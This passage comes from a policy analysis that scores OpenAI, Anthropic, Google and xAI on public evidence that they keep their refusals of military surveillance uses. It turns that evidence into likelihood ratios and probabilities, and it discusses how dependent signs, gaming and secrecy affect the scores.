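| Clean finding from an independent inspector | Kept | Inspector's published report | With great difficulty, if the inspector picks the sample | 3 | 1 | An inspector could miss a breach, and hardly any lab has one |
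| Published record of breaches and terminations | Kept | Transparency reports | Fairly cheaply, by leaving out the worst cases | 3 | 0.9 | A lab that never looks for breaches has little to report |
| Procurement records that match the lab's statements | Kept | SAM.gov, award notices, inventories | At no cost, if the forbidden work is classified | 1.2 | 0.4 if they conflict | Most records would match either way |
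| Specific promise in a securities filing | Binding | Prospectus, annual report | At the risk of a lawsuit | 2.5 | 0.9 | The lab's lawyers would try to remove a false promise |
| Way for staff to report a broken promise outside the lab | Kept | Whistleblowing policy, employment terms | Cheap to write, harder to fake once staff use it | 1.5 | 0.9 | Staff may know first, but secrecy laws still bind them |

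The earlier illustration gave losing a deal a ratio of 8, assuming that sincere labs always keep their word. The ratio here is only 3 because a customer can deceive a sincere lab. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon agreement also overstates the money Anthropic was sure to lose, since HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* shows that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million by August 2025. The threat of being cut off from other customers made the refusal expensive.

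The ratio for an inspector comes from the earlier sampling example, where the inspector had a 31% chance of missing every forbidden project. A clean result is therefore about three times as likely if the lab has no forbidden projects as it is if the lab has them.

A sign that is only partly present, or that no outsider can check, gets a ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged. A sign counts as missing only if the lab could have provided it and an outsider has looked for it.

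### How the four labs score

The next table applies the signs to what was public in early December 2026.

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy changes with reasons | Partly: dated, but the changelog omits the removed military ban | Partly: dated, with reasons for some changes | Partly: dated, but vague about what replaced the bans | Unknown |
| List of exceptions | Missing | Partly: early ones published, later terms in court records | Missing | Unknown |
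| Full contract text | Partly: key excerpts | Missing: redacted papers only | Missing: redacted papers only | Missing: redacted papers only |
| Deal lost over the limit | Missing | Seen | Seen for one drone contest | Missing |
| Route that permits monitoring | Partly: claimed but unproven | Missing on Pentagon networks | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent inspector | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
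| Record of breaches by government customers | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Matching procurement records | Seen in unclassified records | Seen in unclassified records | Conflict over Project Nimbus | Unknown |
| Promise in a securities filing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Way for staff to report outside | Partly: policy published, coverage unclear | Partly: policy published, coverage unclear | Missing | Missing |

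"Missing" here means no public example is known. A lab may have turned down work privately, as Google at first did with the drone contest.

Anthropic announced a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling. The official notice gives the same value and the award record gives the same term, although the notice lists an expected completion date of July 2026, after only one year. Anthropic therefore seems to have described the deal accurately, but this should count only modestly because the records don't show how the Pentagon used Claude.

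Google and xAI are harder to score because they have promised less. Google has dropped its broad refusals, so outsiders can assess little beyond particular claims, such as its description of Nimbus. xAI's rules forbid espionage, but The Intercept found that the 2025 Pentagon agreements with all four labs mention refining models for "intelligence analysis". This does not prove a breach, because analyzing intelligence is different from collecting it in secret. xAI could say which intelligence tasks its rule excludes.

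### From signs to a probability

OpenAI's refusal of domestic mass surveillance is the most useful example to work through, because the company has made a specific promise and is serving the Pentagon under it. The record of other voluntary pledges suggested starting with about even odds (odds of 1) that OpenAI is keeping its promise.

Four of the ten signs change those odds. OpenAI has published no full list of exceptions (a ratio of 0.8), is not known to have lost a deal over surveillance (0.8) and has no public record of breaches by government customers (0.9). The unclassified procurement records fit its statements (1.2). The other six signs have a ratio of 1 because they are partial or unknown or, in the inspector's case, because almost no lab would have an inspector.

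odds = 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.69

probability = 0.69 / 1.69 = 41%

The estimate is below 50% because OpenAI has not provided evidence that a lab in its position could provide, not because of any sign that the Pentagon has misused OpenAI's models. It may be unfair to count against OpenAI that it has not given up a deal over its limits. The company says the Pentagon accepted those limits, so it may never have had to give one up. Without that factor, the estimate would be 46%.

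A person's initial estimate affects their conclusion more than the public evidence does. Someone who starts at 70% ends at 62%, and someone who starts at 30% ends at 23%. The gap between them narrows only from 40 points to 39, even though neither has been careless.

The method gives 67% for Anthropic's refusal of the same use. Almost all of the difference comes from the Pentagon contract Anthropic lost. Without that sign, Anthropic's figure would be 36%, below OpenAI's, because Anthropic has published less of its contract and could not monitor its model on Pentagon networks. The lost contract is weak evidence of what the Pentagon did with Claude before the break, so 67% may be too high for that period.

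### When the signs are not independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each sign is separate evidence, but one decision can produce several signs. If a single secrecy rule explains why OpenAI has published neither its exceptions nor a record of breaches, an outsider should count the two gaps as one. Keeping only the larger penalty raises the estimate from 41% to 43%.

The error becomes serious when several good signs appear at once. Suppose OpenAI published its exceptions, its full contract and its record of breaches on the same day, and all three looked sound. Multiplying their ratios as if the signs were independent gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24, which raises OpenAI's probability to 96%.

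Suppose instead that labs release such documents as a package, so that any lab that publishes its breaches also publishes the other two. If 15% of labs whose refusals hold and 5% of other labs would release the package, the whole package has a ratio of 3, and the probability is 74%. The first calculation used the same documents but counted one decision to be open three times.

At that point, a sign from someone the lab doesn't control adds much more. If an independent inspector reported a clean result, the estimate would rise from 74% to about 90%. An outsider with limited time should therefore look for evidence from the customer, a court or an inspector before reading a fourth document from the lab.

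### Gaming, secrecy and bad publicity

Labs will learn to produce whatever outsiders reward. If lists of exceptions became standard, perhaps 90% of labs whose refusals hold would publish one, and so would 80% of labs whose refusals don't. Publishing a list would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, though not publishing one would become stronger evidence against a lab, with a ratio of 0.5. A lab could also hide one important exception among 40 trivial ones. Outsiders therefore need to revise the weights regularly, and the signs that are easiest to produce will lose their value first.

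Some attempts to game these signs would still help outsiders. If a lab publishes its full contract only to improve its score, anyone can still read how the contract defines surveillance. The signs that matter most are also harder to game because they depend on another party. For example, a lab can't easily arrange a clean finding from an inspector it neither chose nor pays.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. A military customer may have good reasons to hide how it uses a model, and a sincere lab can't publish what the law forbids it to reveal. Scoring such gaps as "unknown" avoids punishing the lab, but the outsider still can't tell whether the lab is keeping to its stated refusals.

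OMB requires an agency that can't release some details of an AI use to publish the rest, and bars it from withholding details to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. By that sensible standard, a lab and the Pentagon could keep prompts, targets and unit names secret, but they should publish definitions and exceptions. If they say even those are classified, a congressional committee could check the claim.

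Openness also attracts criticism. If one lab reports that it caught 12 government users breaking its rules and cut them off, while another reports nothing, the first will get the bad headlines, even though the second may have missed 30 breaches because it never looked. Something similar has already happened to OpenAI. The Intercept obtained and criticized its classified-network documents before receiving Google's or xAI's.

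Counting critical news stories would favor the labs that disclose least. It is fairer to compare labs on the same sign, and to score that sign as missing when a lab was free to speak but stayed silent. An admitted breach should still count heavily against a lab that knew about it and let the customer continue.
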